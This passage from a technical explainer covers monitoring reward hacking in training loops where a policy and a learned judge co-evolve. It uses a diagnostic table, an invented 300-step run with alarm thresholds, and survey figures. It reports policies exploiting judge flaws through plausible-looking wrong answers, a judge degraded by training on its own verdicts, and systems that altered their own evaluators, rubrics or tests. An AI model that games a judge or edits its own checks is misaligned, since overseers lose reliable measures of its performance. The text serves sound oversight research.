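You can often identify the cause of a problem by combining these measurements, but not from any single one. In this table, "gold accuracy" can come from an answer key or, on open-ended tasks, from a gold judge.

| Live judge's acceptance | Frozen copy's acceptance | Gold accuracy | Live judge's FPR | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Flat or falls | Healthy improvement |
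| Rises | Rises about as much | Flat or falls | Rises | The policy is exploiting a fixed flaw |
| Rises | Rises much less, or falls | Flat or falls | Rises | Joint drift |
| Falls | Stays high | Flat or rises | Falls | An update has repaired the judge |
| Any of these | Any of these | Disagrees with fresh human labels | Unreliable | The gold judge is ageing |

The last row needs human labels because an outdated gold judge can produce the same patterns as the other rows. It may fail to score better answers higher, which makes real progress look like exploitation, or the policy may have learned to fool it too, so that exploitation looks like healthy improvement.

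Joint drift and exploitation often occur together. When both judges accept more wrong answers but the live judge's rate has risen more, the cross-scoring grid shows how much of the increase came from joint drift and how much from exploitation.

### An invented run

This run and its numbers are invented. A policy and its judge train together for 300 steps. At each reading, the developer checks the policy's answers to 500 reserved questions against an answer key, one answer per question.

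| Step | Live judge accepts | Frozen copy accepts | Gold accuracy | Live judge's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% | 40% | 20% |
| 60 | 54% | 54% | 48% | 19% |
| 120 | 63% | 62% | 48% | 37% |
| 180 | 52% | 61% | 49% | 15% |
| 240 | 70% | 57% | 48% | 45% |

The developer will tolerate an FPR of up to 25% and has set the alarm to go off at any reading above 34%. At least 250 of the 500 answers are wrong at every reading. If the true FPR is 25%, a reading based on 250 wrong answers has a standard error of

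√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 2.7 percentage points

A reading above 34% would be 3.3 standard errors too high, which happens by chance about 0.05% of the time. With 35 readings scheduled over 300 steps, the chance of any false alarm is at most about 35 × 0.05%, or 1.8%. This limit holds even if reusing the same questions makes the readings correlated. If the true FPR rises to 40%, a single reading will set off the alarm about 97% of the time.

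Lowering the alarm level to 30% would give each reading a 3.4% chance of a false alarm. That is more than one false alarm per run on average, and each could lead to a needless human audit. Li describes an even worse practice as standard in the industry, repeating a test at the 5% level after every new observation.

At step 60, both judges accept more answers and accuracy has risen by 8 points, so the policy is improving. By step 120, accuracy has stalled, the alarm has gone off, and the frozen copy accepts nearly as many answers as the live judge, so the policy is exploiting a flaw that the judge had from the start. Human auditors find many tidy solutions with a mistake in the middle, like the 150 km answer to the train question. The developer retrains the judge on labelled examples of this mistake from other questions.

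By step 180, the repair has worked. The live judge's FPR is down to 15% and accuracy hasn't dropped, while the frozen copy still accepts the old mistakes. The reward has fallen by 11 points since step 120, which would look alarming without these other measurements.

The alarm goes off again at step 240. This time the frozen copy accepts fewer answers than before, while the live judge accepts far more. In cross-scoring, the live judge accepts 45% of the current wrong answers and the frozen copy accepts 26%, so the judge has changed for the worse. The developer discovers that the judge's recent updates used labels from its own verdicts, restores both models from step 180, and continues training with labels from the answer key.

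The same run includes open-ended requests, for which the developer uses a gold judge in place of an answer key. At step 300, the gold judge passes 45% of the responses, while people pass 57% of a random sample of 200, with a standard error of 3.5 points. The difference is more than three standard errors, so the gold judge is probably out of date. Until the developer replaces it, they can't use its scores to tell whether those responses are getting better.

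### How often researchers report such evidence

Only studies that record both the reward and an outside measure throughout training can provide lead times like these. Chen and colleagues looked for such evidence in the 90 self-improvement studies mentioned earlier. They found that 60% reported an evaluation on held-out tasks, but only 11% gave development and audit scores for the same rounds, and only 22% audited two or more repeated runs of the whole loop.

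Even these figures may be too high. An AI assistant helped with the coding, and a person independently coded a random sample. A third reader sided with the person in 174 of the 177 cases where the two codings differed. Of the 22 sampled studies that belong to the group of 90, 45% had an evaluation on held-out tasks and 14% had audited repeats, according to the final codes. The counts cover only studies that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so they may not describe research on learned judges in general.

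In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those reported no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.
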